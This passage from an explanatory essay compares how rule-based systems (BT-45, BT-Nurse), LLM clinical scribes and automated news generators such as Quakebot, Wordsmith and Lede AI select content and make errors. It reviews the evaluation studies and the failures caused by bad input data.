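BT-45's account of the line was better than the clinicians', which omitted that the attempts failed. But its statement that the heart rate "stayed at around 151" is hard to reconcile with the rate of 163 that the clinicians give for the end of the period, and it is wrong if the clinicians read the graph correctly. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that the program had trouble identifying long-term trends when the data also contained short-term patterns such as spikes.

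### Scoring the decisions

*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) tested BT-45 with 35 doctors and nurses from the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Each participant saw 24 scenarios from the records of former patients, with eight shown as graphs, eight as clinicians' summaries and eight as BT-45 summaries. The researchers varied which scenarios appeared in which format. Participants had three minutes per scenario to tick any number of 18 actions, one of which was to do nothing. Nobody told them that a computer had written some of the texts.

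Three clinicians had decided beforehand which actions were appropriate, inappropriate or neutral (unnecessary but harmless) in each scenario. The score was

(appropriate actions chosen / all appropriate actions) − (inappropriate actions chosen / all inappropriate actions)

In the scenario above, four actions were appropriate: adjusting the monitoring equipment, comforting the baby, managing its temperature and analysing a blood sample. Two were neutral and the other twelve, such as a blood transfusion or an X-ray, were inappropriate. A nurse who ticked only the monitoring equipment would score 1/4, or 0.25. If she also ticked the X-ray, she would lose 1/12 and score 0.17. Missing an appropriate action therefore lowered the score three times as much as choosing an inappropriate one, which is questionable when the inappropriate action might harm a baby.

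| Average score | Graphs | Clinicians' text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The clinicians' texts did significantly better than both the graphs and BT-45's texts in pairwise comparisons. The test of all three formats together fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), although an analysis by scenario instead of by participant gave a clearer result. Scores for BT-45 and the graphs did not differ significantly. That doesn't prove the two were equally good, but it is a respectable result for a new format, since staff used the graphs every day. Differences between staff groups were not significant either, so BT-45's low score among the eight junior nurses is only weak evidence of a real difference.

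The researchers also scored participants' choices in two other ways. The clinicians' texts again did best on the share of appropriate actions that participants chose, a kind of recall, so these texts seem to have helped people think of more of the right actions. The researchers found no significant differences in the share of chosen actions that were appropriate, a kind of precision.

Two details of the design probably put BT-45 at a disadvantage. First, the clinicians who wrote the human summaries also decided which actions were appropriate. A computer scientist checked their texts for medical interpretation and recommended changes, but the clinicians' views about the right action could still have influenced which facts they included. Second, BT-45 had to select all its content itself, while the graphs benefited from the clinicians' judgement because they marked events such as transfusions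 only if the clinicians' texts mentioned them.

### Overlap with the clinicians' texts

Reiter and colleagues also compared the events mentioned in each text, using a measure called MASI. MASI divides the number of events that both texts mention by the number that at least one mentions. The result is then multiplied by 1 if the two sets of events are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap but each has events the other lacks. The average score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers called this low and concluded that BT-45 and the clinicians chose different content.

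The score may make the difference look larger than it was. Suppose two texts each mention eight events and have six in common. Together they mention ten different events, so the score is 6/10 × 1/3, or 0.20. That is slightly below BT-45's average, even though the two texts share most of their content.

More importantly, overlap did not predict usefulness, since BT-45's scores were no closer to the clinicians' in scenarios where the two texts mentioned similar events. With only 24 scenarios, the team could have detected only a fairly strong relationship, but there is good reason to expect a weak one. MASI gives all events the same weight, although omitting the one event that should change the reader's mind can do more harm than omitting five minor ones. The word counts for the Shipping Forecast had a similar problem, because they treated "poor" like any other word.

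### True sentences in a confusing order

The final paragraph of BT-45's summary reports that skin oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Participants complained about passages like this because 9.3 is higher than 8.1.

Between the two falls, the reading had risen sharply to about 19 kPa. BT-45 rated both falls as medically important and gave the rise a lower rating, partly because it classed such a high reading as an artefact. Reiter and colleagues consider that classification correct. Both sentences describe the sensor's readings accurately, and someone checking each one separately against the data would find no error. However, "decreased" implies that the value was higher before, and the last value the reader saw was 8.1.

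BT-45 also treated the artefact inconsistently. If the reading of 19 was false, the drop from 19 to 9.3 was not a drop in the baby's oxygen and probably showed the sensor returning to normal. The program discarded the rise as a sensor problem but reported the fall as a medical event. A summary could reasonably mention both or leave out both.

Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of continuity, by analogy with film-making, where scenes shot weeks apart have to fit together. The clinicians made a similar mistake. In their summary, the baby's toe temperature falls to 35.4 °C and later "falls" to 35.7 °C, but no one complained. The researchers suspect that readers notice such an inconsistency more when the two statements are close together, as they were in BT-45's text.

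BT-45 could also mislead readers about time. It reported three failed attempts to insert a line "at 13:53", when staff began the first one. That is acceptable for a series of failures. But if the third attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, the program would have written that the line went in at 13:53 after three attempts. The recorded start time for the whole process would have been correct, but readers would have taken it as the time of the successful insertion, which was 15 minutes later.

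### Facts that mattered for the decision

For each scenario, the clinicians had identified one main action, such as clearing the baby's airway by suction. Grouping the results by main action shows where BT-45's texts fell short:

| Main action | Clinicians' text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
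| Adjust air pressure support | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

These are average scores for all the appropriate actions, so the 0.22 in the first row doesn't mean that 22% of participants chose to adjust the equipment. Each row covers only three scenarios, and the researchers looked for a pattern after seeing the results. Still, the clinicians' entire advantage came from the situations in the first three rows, where their texts average 0.58 and BT-45's average 0.33. In the other five rows, BT-45 is slightly ahead, with 0.34 against 0.30. Reiter and colleagues identified a likely cause for the clinicians' advantage in each of the first three.

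The scenario with the confusing oxygen readings belongs in the first row. Its main action was to adjust the monitoring equipment, and the clinicians' summary gives plenty of evidence for this. Skin oxygen reaches 19.2 and carbon dioxide 0.4, both implausible values, and the text refers to several episodes of artefact. The core temperature jumps to 40 °C and then drops to 28.5 °C in a few minutes, which suggests that the probe had moved, not that the baby had cooled. BT-45's text mentions the jump but not the drop. It reports one spike in oxygen, to a less suspicious 14.8, and never mentions artefacts. The program's rules detected signs of a faulty sensor but used them to tidy the summary, which removed the information the reader most needed.

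BT-45 often included the right facts about temperature but separated them. In one scenario it gave the core temperature as 36.4 °C and the toe temperature as 34.0 °C, then reported in a new paragraph that the toe temperature had decreased to 33.4 °C. The clinicians wrote "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", followed by nearly the same figures for T2, the toe temperature. Staff need to compare the two temperatures because a baby's feet can cool while the core stays warm, and the clinicians' "but" makes the contrast explicit. Across all 24 scenarios, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, while the clinicians wrote three.

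This problem arose because BT-45 organised its texts mainly around important events and their causes, and grouped related measurements only as a secondary step. The clinicians gave much more priority to organising their texts by bodily system, such as breathing or circulation. BT-45 also had difficulty detecting patterns that lasted minutes instead of seconds, such as slow changes in temperature.

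Readers needed an overview when a baby required no treatment. "He is warm centrally" gives one for the core temperature, while "Core Temperature (T1) = 36.4" leaves the reader to judge whether the value is good. BT-45 was built to describe events, and an uneventful period had few. It could list starting values and small changes, but it didn't state that the baby had been stable. Readers couldn't safely infer this from a lack of reported problems, because the program might have omitted problems it rated as unimportant.

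At the team's request, two discourse analysts compared some of BT-45's texts with the clinicians'. They thought the clinicians had been much better at linking related events into a coherent whole, and noted that BT-45's texts had no conclusion. Reiter and colleagues agreed, and came to see most of BT-45's faults as failures of narrative. This description is useful, but it covers some quite different problems. Better linking words could connect the two temperatures, but readers still wouldn't learn about a sensor fault that the program had already left out.

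### BT-Nurse on a working ward

BT-Nurse had to work with live data. Nurses at the Edinburgh unit entered hourly measurements, drugs, equipment settings and notes into an electronic patient record, and the program wrote its summary from this record and the monitors' readings without any extra data entry. Hunter, Freer and colleagues report in *BT-Nurse* that some sections, such as the baby's current status, had an essentially fixed structure. To describe the shift, the program picked a few key events by medical significance and built a paragraph around each.

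The team tested BT-Nurse for two months. Towards the end of selected shifts, it produced a summary at the cot-side in under a minute, and the outgoing nurse, the incoming nurse or both assessed it. The 54 nurses completed 165 trials, each of which was one nurse's assessment of one summary. They found the summary understandable in 90% of trials, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. Most of the other answers were neutral. In 5.5% of trials, the nurse disagreed that the summary was accurate.

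The 70% reflects nurses' judgments of whole summaries, so it doesn't measure precision. A nurse might call a summary accurate despite a small mistake, or give a neutral answer because of one doubtful sentence among many correct ones. Outgoing nurses disagreed with the accuracy statement in 9.6% of trials, compared with 2.2% for incoming nurses. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but outgoing nurses were better placed to spot mistakes because they had cared for the baby during the shift. Hunter and colleagues couldn't calculate precision and recall against human texts because nurses on the unit didn't write detailed handover reports.

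The nurses' comments are more informative. The researchers divided them into 237 points, of which 185 were about content, including 109 about missing content and 46 about incorrect content. Only 11 of the 237 were about language, and most of those reflected personal preference. Eight others were about the lack of causal links or of an overall picture, problems BT-45 also had. Some comments were positive, including one from a nurse who wrote that the program had picked up a change in heart-rate trend that she had missed.

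### Planned omissions and errors of selection

Many of the 109 comments asked for content that BT-Nurse was not designed to include. The developers had time to cover only two of the ten bodily systems in a nursing summary, breathing and circulation. A summary that omitted feeding was incomplete for a nurse planning the next shift, but the omission was a limit of scope that more development would fix, not an error by the program.

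Other omissions were errors of selection, in which BT-Nurse covered a subject but left out an important fact about it. One nurse pointed out that a baby was "VERY small" and that the summary should have mentioned the size of its breathing tube (2.0). BT-Nurse never reported tube sizes because they usually aren't important. A programmer could add a rule to report unusually small tubes, but only after someone noticed the need, and other exceptions might require different rules.

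Hunter and colleagues don't give separate totals for planned omissions and errors of selection, but they report that even with planned omissions excluded, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. They concluded that BT-Nurse under-reported, whereas forecasters' edits to SumTime-Mousam's drafts had suggested that it over-reported. But unlike the forecasters, the nurses could ask for more information without having to write it.

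### Errors in spite of rules

The 46 comments about incorrect content show that writing from explicit rules did not make BT-Nurse accurate. Most of these errors came from software bugs. For example, the program sometimes listed a problem as current after staff had resolved it, because it misread a table in the patient database. This error could lead an incoming nurse to plan care for a condition the baby no longer had. A programmer could find and correct the cause, as with the template that reported a victory after a draw, but the bug was still there when the program was running on a ward.

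Some errors came from the patient record itself, because BT-Nurse could faithfully repeat something a nurse had entered incorrectly. BT-Nurse also tried to fill some gaps in the record. When nobody had entered the time a baby received a breathing tube, it estimated the time from the hourly notes on ventilation. That estimate might help a nurse, but a strict checker would mark an exact time as unsupported.

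*Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012), a longer account of the project, reports that electronic data intended mainly for display to staff were difficult to work with. An experienced nurse can interpret an ambiguous entry or see that one is out of date, but a program needs a rule for each case. The researchers concluded that BT-Nurse needed considerable engineering before any hospital could deploy it, and that it had to become as accurate as the patient record.

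### Importance before the decision

Fixing bugs would not have solved the sensor problem, because BT-45 rated events by their medical importance, while what a reader needs depends on the decision they have to make. A false oxygen reading distracts a doctor who is deciding how to treat a baby's breathing, but it is the most important fact in the data for a nurse who should be repositioning the sensor. Reiter and colleagues accept that BT-45 would have been right to ignore the artefacts if the baby had needed medical treatment, so raising the rating of every artefact would have made other summaries worse.

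They considered having the program make its own diagnosis first and then select content to suit it. They weren't sure this was feasible, or even desirable. If the program wrongly concluded that the baby needed treatment, it would leave out the signs of a faulty sensor, and staff reading the summary would be less likely to notice the mistake.

Nurses and doctors used BT-45's summaries to decide whether to treat the baby, adjust a sensor or do nothing, so its developers had to set the importance of each event before anyone knew which decision it would affect. SumTime-Mousam's developers, by contrast, could find out in advance that a rig supervisor needed to know when the wind would drop below a certain speed.

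## Clinical notes written by language models

Unlike BT-Nurse, an AI scribe starts from a conversation. It transcribes what the doctor and patient say, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note for the doctor to check and sign. Hospitals also use language models to summarise existing records, for example when a patient goes home.

Nurses criticised BT-Nurse more for missing content than for incorrect content. Most studies of language models have also found more omissions than unsupported statements, although the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers count them.

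### Errors graded for harm

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested GPT-4 on mock consultations in which actors played the patients. The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note. They marked every sentence that the transcript didn't support, and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript whose content was missing from the note. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

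| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two error rates understate the difference, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes, and a lot of what is said in a consultation doesn't belong in a note. On average, a note had nine times as many omissions as unsupported statements. Some of those omissions probably belonged to the same fact, since a doctor's question and the patient's answer take up at least two sentences.

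Asgari and colleagues stress that an unsupported statement was much more likely to be a major error than an omission was. An invented instruction in a treatment plan can lead directly to the wrong treatment, while many omitted details hardly matter. But omissions were so much more common that they still made up 77% of all major errors.

An early prompt asked for a very concise note. A later one also told the model to include all important negative findings (such as the absence of fever), state whether the patient had drug allergies, and give each medicine's dose, frequency and purpose. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10, minor omissions from 114 to 74, and major unsupported statements from 4 to 1. The template also changed, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

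The gains may be smaller in practice, because the team kept revising the prompts based on their results on the same consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. The GPT-4 version they tested is now very old. In one experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Four studies, four ways of counting

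In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the results with earlier studies. In one of these, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had trainee doctors read scripts aloud to two other scribes and point out errors in the notes. In another, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians to assess notes of their own consultations.

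| | Writer | Sample | Who judged | What counted as an omission | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 450 notes | Two doctors per note | A relevant transcript sentence missing from the note | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 127 errors | Trainee doctors, then two reviewers | Whatever the reader thought was missing | 83% and 54% of errors |
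| Taylor and colleagues | A commercial scribe | 356 notes | The patients' own physicians | Whatever the physician thought was missing | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | 565 notes | Language models, with samples checked by clinicians | An important fact that appears nowhere in the note | 23% of errors, 15% of notes |

The last column mixes percentages of sentences, errors and notes, so most of its figures can't be compared with each other. Even figures with the same unit depend on how strict the judges were. Fox and colleagues used one language model to search the notes for possible errors and two models from different developers to try to refute each one. They then had one of those two models judge 1,295 possible errors again with more lenient instructions. The first time, it was told to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and it confirmed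 9.3% of them. When it was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

Fox and colleagues attribute their low share of omissions mainly to their method. Strictness alone can't explain it, because omissions were 22% of the errors confirmed under the strict instruction and only 28% under the lenient one. The search probably contributed, because eleven of its twelve passes over each note were each for a specific kind of error, and only one of those was specifically for omissions.

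Definitions can matter just as much. Staff in Ontario tested 20 AI scribes with simulated consultations before the province approved them in 2024. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 17 of the 20 missed important details about patients' mental health. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), apparently describing the same tests, says that 30% had incomplete documentation or omissions, which would be six of the 20.

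Studies of hospital summaries also point to omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected 147 comments from ten physicians on summaries of patient records. The physicians reported 46 omissions and five unsupported statements, according to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair came from a language model. They rated the model's versions less complete than the physicians' but about as correct. They also found the model's versions more concise, so some of the missing content may have been an acceptable loss for a shorter text.

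Across these studies, omission is the most common error when a language model selects what to include, at least when people judge the errors. The conclusion is weaker for current commercial scribes, because the largest count of their errors relied on language models to judge them.

### Three missing facts, or one, or nine

A reader can check a statement in the note by looking for support in the transcript. To find an omission, the reader needs a list of what the note should contain, because there is no statement to check.

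Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had a cough for three weeks and has coughed up blood once. She takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and is allergic to penicillin. The doctor requests a chest X-ray and tells her to phone the same day if she coughs up blood again. The next doctor needs all six facts, but the note reads: "Cough for three weeks. Takes ramipril. Chest X-ray requested."

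The transcript supports every word, so precision is 100%. The number of omissions depends on the list:

| List | Facts on the list | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six needed facts | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Standard headings (symptom, medicines, allergies, tests) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Facts most likely to affect treatment (blood, allergy, X-ray) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The six facts and six remarks about work and family | 12 | 9 | 75% |

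All four lists give the same share of notes with an omission, which is the measure Taylor and colleagues used. The list of standard headings doesn't catch the most alarming omission, the blood, even though the list looks reasonable.

The checker also has to decide where in the note a fact may appear. If the last sentence were "Chest X-ray requested because she coughed up blood", Fox and colleagues would count the symptom as present, but a checker who expected it in the patient's history would count it as missing.

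A clinician's note of the same consultation is an unreliable source for the list. In a second paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and in the collection that Asgari and colleagues had used, missing facts were the most common kind. Comparing a scribe's note with a clinician's would therefore miss any omission the clinician had also made.

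### Required fields

In a separate series of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 filled in a fixed set of fields instead of writing freely. Major omissions fell from 61 to none over several revisions of the prompt. The fields alone can't explain the drop, because the first version already had them. The revisions added more detailed instructions about what to write in them.

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that recorded medication histories from video. Of 2,160 items, such as a medicine's name or strength, it got 36 wrong and left out 10. Omissions usually outnumber errors, but having a fixed set of items to record may reverse that pattern. Video also helped, because a camera can capture details that nobody says aloud.

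A model can also invent an answer to fill a field. In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient's reply about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Asgari and colleagues prompted the model to write "not mentioned" or "unknown" when the transcript had no answer, and this instruction seems essential for any required field.

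Forms work best when designers know what readers will need. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* had a model answer a set of questions about patients with heart failure, with links to the original documents. With these summaries, physicians often reviewed records faster and were no less accurate, but the same questions would be of little use for a patient who came in with a cough.

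### Checklists

A checklist made from each transcript avoids the limits of a standard form. Fox and colleagues tested this idea with LLM judges, which are language models that grade another system's text. They made 500 pairs of notes by removing, adding or altering a fact in one note of each pair, and asked the judges to score each note. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower in roughly 79–94% of pairs, depending on the judge's instructions. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

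Instructions to look for missing information didn't solve the problem, but listing the important facts first helped much more. In one method, a model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a later step checked the note for each fact. This caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to do both steps, with time to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods were weak when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

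Even the better method therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. The results may also overstate how well checklists work, because the researchers used a similar list of facts to create the omissions. A longer list isn't necessarily better. A simple version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged almost every complete note, much as the longest list in the cough example counts missing remarks about family as omissions.

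Asgari and colleagues had also asked a model, GPT-4, to list the facts first, but they used the list to write the note. Compared with an ordinary prompt, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major unsupported statements from 4 to 25. GPT-4's age may explain part of the increase. Also, a model that writes from the list alone can't include a fact the list lacks, whereas a checker whose list lacks that fact may miss one omission.

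### A second pass over the source

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to find information in a patient's record that a language model's summary leaves out. They trained a smaller model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the record a clinician's summary would cover. For a new patient, OmitEHR selects the 100 sentences this model scores highest, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. OmitEHR treats the sentences that aren't covered as possible omissions.

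In a test of this method on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed up to ten possible omissions per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini chose the important sentences. Several sentences can describe the same fact, so the number of distinct omissions may be lower. Nobody counted the omissions that the program missed.

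When a model learns from past summaries, programmers don't have to write rules for what is important, but the model also learns clinicians' habits. If clinicians routinely leave out something that matters, the model will probably rank it low too.

### Clinician review

Scribe companies rely on the doctor to catch remaining errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained deliberate errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the other errors, whereas the LLM judges were especially bad at noticing omissions.

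A smaller study suggests that some of these misses are harmless. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one unsupported statement, which described a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the statement. When the same six physicians wrote notes by hand, 58% of their notes lacked the item missing from the corresponding draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important, but it could also mean that doctors tend to forget the same things.

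Doctors can probably review a note more easily after a consultation, because they can compare it with their own memory. Someone checking a summary of another doctor's patient can't do this and would have to read the full record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Importance without hand-written rules

A language model can recognise that a baby is small enough for the size of its breathing tube to matter, whereas BT-Nurse would have needed a special rule. It can also work from a patient's own description of a symptom, which would take a great many rules to interpret. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a simulated patient record higher than a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less important information. These results are encouraging, but none of the studies compared a language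 model with a rule-based system on the same patients.

Language models also make mistakes when interpreting conversation, which BT-Nurse never had to do. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed his mind and chose a wrist brace. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received.

Models also judge importance inconsistently. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the same details by importance, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given written criteria for each grade, scored 0.66 on a larger set. The criteria were much shorter than BT-Nurse's code, but people still had to decide what mattered and write it down.

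## News stories generated from wrong data

BT-Nurse sometimes repeated a mistake that a nurse had typed into the patient record, but its readers worked on the ward and could look at the baby. Readers of a computer-written news story usually can't check the data behind it. Some of these stories also appear within a minute or two of the data arriving, before anyone has time to question a wrong figure.

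### An earthquake from 1925

The Los Angeles Times used a program called Quakebot to report on earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS). When an alert arrived for an earthquake above a certain magnitude, Quakebot copied the details into a pre-written template and saved the story for an editor to review (iMediaEthics, 2017).

In June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the recorded location of an earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The correction should only have changed a historical database, but the alert software treated it as a new event. On 21 June it emailed subscribers an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, dated 29 June 2025. The software used Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, and GCN's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) quotes a Caltech seismologist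 as explaining that 1925 "wrapped around in the software and became 2025".

The Los Angeles Times's Quakebot story was online at 4:52 p.m., a minute after the alert, according to The Washington Post's *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). An automated tweet placed the earthquake in Isla Vista, a community near Santa Barbara. The newspaper's log of updates lists the first correction at 4:55, but the retraction took 20 minutes according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). The Times deleted the tweet and told its followers that the earthquake had happened in 1925.

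The story was false because there had been no earthquake, but it was faithful to the alert on magnitude and location. It may not have been faithful on timing. LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* paraphrases the story as reporting that the earthquake "had just struck", but the alert gave a date eight years in the future. If the template presented every alert as a new earthquake, it added a statement that the alert contradicted.

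A rule that compared the alert's date with the current date would have stopped the story. People at other news organisations made this check themselves. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, the date kept most of them from acting on the alert.

In May 2015, sensors in Northern California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS mistakenly reported three earthquakes in California, with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. The Times published Quakebot's stories about all three. Checking the date would not have caught these errors. The Tow Center's guide to automated journalism, *Potentials*, suggests comparing alerts with Twitter, because people tweet as soon as they feel the ground shake. This check works because the tweets don't depend on the same sensors. The USGS counted zero tweets per minute containing the word "earthquake" for the false alarms and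 56 for the real earthquake off Japan.

The Times told iMediaEthics that an editor reviewed every Quakebot story before publication. If so, editors missed three false earthquakes in 2015, and in 2017 an editor had about a minute to notice the wrong year. The Washington Post, however, describes the 2017 story as published automatically. The USGS has since added a step in which a person confirms such alerts.

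### A share split

In 2014, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, began using a program called Wordsmith to write stories about company earnings. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research compile the figures, and the AP's editors helped set the rules. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how the editors had to specify what counted as a large gap between a company's profit and analysts' forecasts, and when a missed forecast belonged in the headline.

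On 15 July 2015 Netflix reported a profit of 6 cents per share. Its shares had just split seven for one, so shareholders held seven times as many shares, each worth a seventh as much. The data from Zacks didn't reflect the split and still gave the forecast as 32 cents. Since 6 is less than 32, Wordsmith applied the rule for a missed forecast, and the AP's headline was "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", as Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* records. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the story as also saying that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year".

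A 71% fall to the new price of about $98 implies a price of about $338 at the start of the year. The story's mistake becomes clear when all the figures are in both units:

| | Per old share | Per new share | Unit in the AP's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 42 cents | 6 cents | new |
| Forecast | 32 cents | 4.6 cents | old |
| Price at the start of the year | $338 | $48 | old |
| Price on 15 July | $686 | $98 | new |

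Wordsmith compared figures for two different kinds of share. Using either kind consistently, Netflix beat the forecast and its share price had doubled. Each figure was correct for its own kind of share, so an editor checking them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

The AP corrected the story, but other outlets had already republished it and some uncorrected copies stayed online. Philana Patterson, the editor who had helped train the software, told Nieman Reports, "If the data's bad you get a bad story." She is right, but Netflix (2015) had announced the split on 23 June, three weeks earlier, and a program could have checked a list of upcoming splits before comparing any figures. The AP's human reporter compared the profit with the right forecast but wrongly said the split had happened the previous week, which the AP also had to correct (Liedtke, *Correction*).

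A simple range check would have held back any story in which a share price changed by more than, say, half, but Wordsmith had no such check. The story's figures could also have been checked against each other. Netflix's total profit was $26.3 million, or 6 cents a share, which implies about 440 million shares. A forecast of 32 cents a share would therefore mean that analysts had expected a profit of about $140 million, more than five times the actual figure. Such a large miss should have looked suspicious, because Netflix's revenue was in line with analysts' forecasts.

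Range checks also stop true stories. Share prices sometimes collapse, and readers particularly need to know when they do, so a program should send a story that fails the check to an editor instead of discarding it.

Despite the Netflix story, automation seems to have made the AP's earnings reports more accurate. Lou Ferrara, the AP executive who oversaw the project, told the Tow Center that errors had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mainly because the software didn't mistype or transpose digits. The AP still uses the same supplier and software. A July 2026 story, which reported that Netflix had earned 80 cents a share against a forecast of 79, was credited to Automated Insights, Wordsmith's maker, and used data from Zacks (Associated Press, 2026).

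### Placeholders in print

In August 2023 newspapers owned by Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, published high-school sports reports generated by a service called Lede AI. Despite the name, it didn't use a language model. Jay Allred, one of its founders, explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that the software used the scores to classify each game, for example as a close match, a blowout or a comeback. It then chose a human-written template for that kind of game and filled in the details.

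One soccer report in the Columbus Dispatch began by saying that the Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT had defeated the Westerville North LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT 2-1, with both placeholders left unfilled. The newspaper updated its Lede AI stories and added a note about correcting "errors in coding, programming or style", according to CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*. Gannett paused the project in all its markets.

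The mascots may well have been in the database, although the sentence looks like a case of missing data. Allred blamed bugs in custom code for Gannett that put a variable where the mascot's name should have been. Quoted in Awful Announcing (2023), he admits that the company tested this code less than usual because it wanted to be ready for the opening night of the football season. Earlier, a person had edited every story for six to eight weeks before the software published any on its own, according to Nieman Lab's *Why Richland Source built a system for automating high school sports articles* (2019).

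Whatever the cause, the template had no value for the mascot, and the software published the story anyway. A one-line check could have blocked any text that still contained double brackets. A second template without mascots would have been better, since "Worthington Christian defeated Westerville North 2-1" is complete without them.

Readers also complained that the reports named no players. That information was missing because, according to Allred, no data set for high-school sports is reliable enough to supply it. The templates had no slot for a goalscorer, so the software couldn't invent one, but a language model asked to write a livelier report from the same score could.

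Comparing each finished text with its data would have caught the placeholders. It would not have flagged the earthquake's magnitude, or the missed forecast if the checker used the same unadjusted figures as Wordsmith. To catch those errors, a program has to check the data before writing, either against an outside source, such as a clock, or for internal consistency.

### Models that disbelieve their input

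Programmers have to think of each of these checks in advance. A language model has broad general knowledge, so it might flag an implausible value that nobody wrote a rule for. Given today's date, it would probably flag an alert with a future date. The Netflix split would be harder to catch, because the company had announced it only three weeks before the story and most models' training data would not have included it. A model that had learned that Netflix shares cost several hundred dollars might even flag the correct price of $98 as an error.

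Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models write less faithfully from data that conflicts with what they have learned. They converted questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into triples, which are facts in the form subject, relation, object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real people, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented names. This gave 2,847 sets of one to nine triples, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

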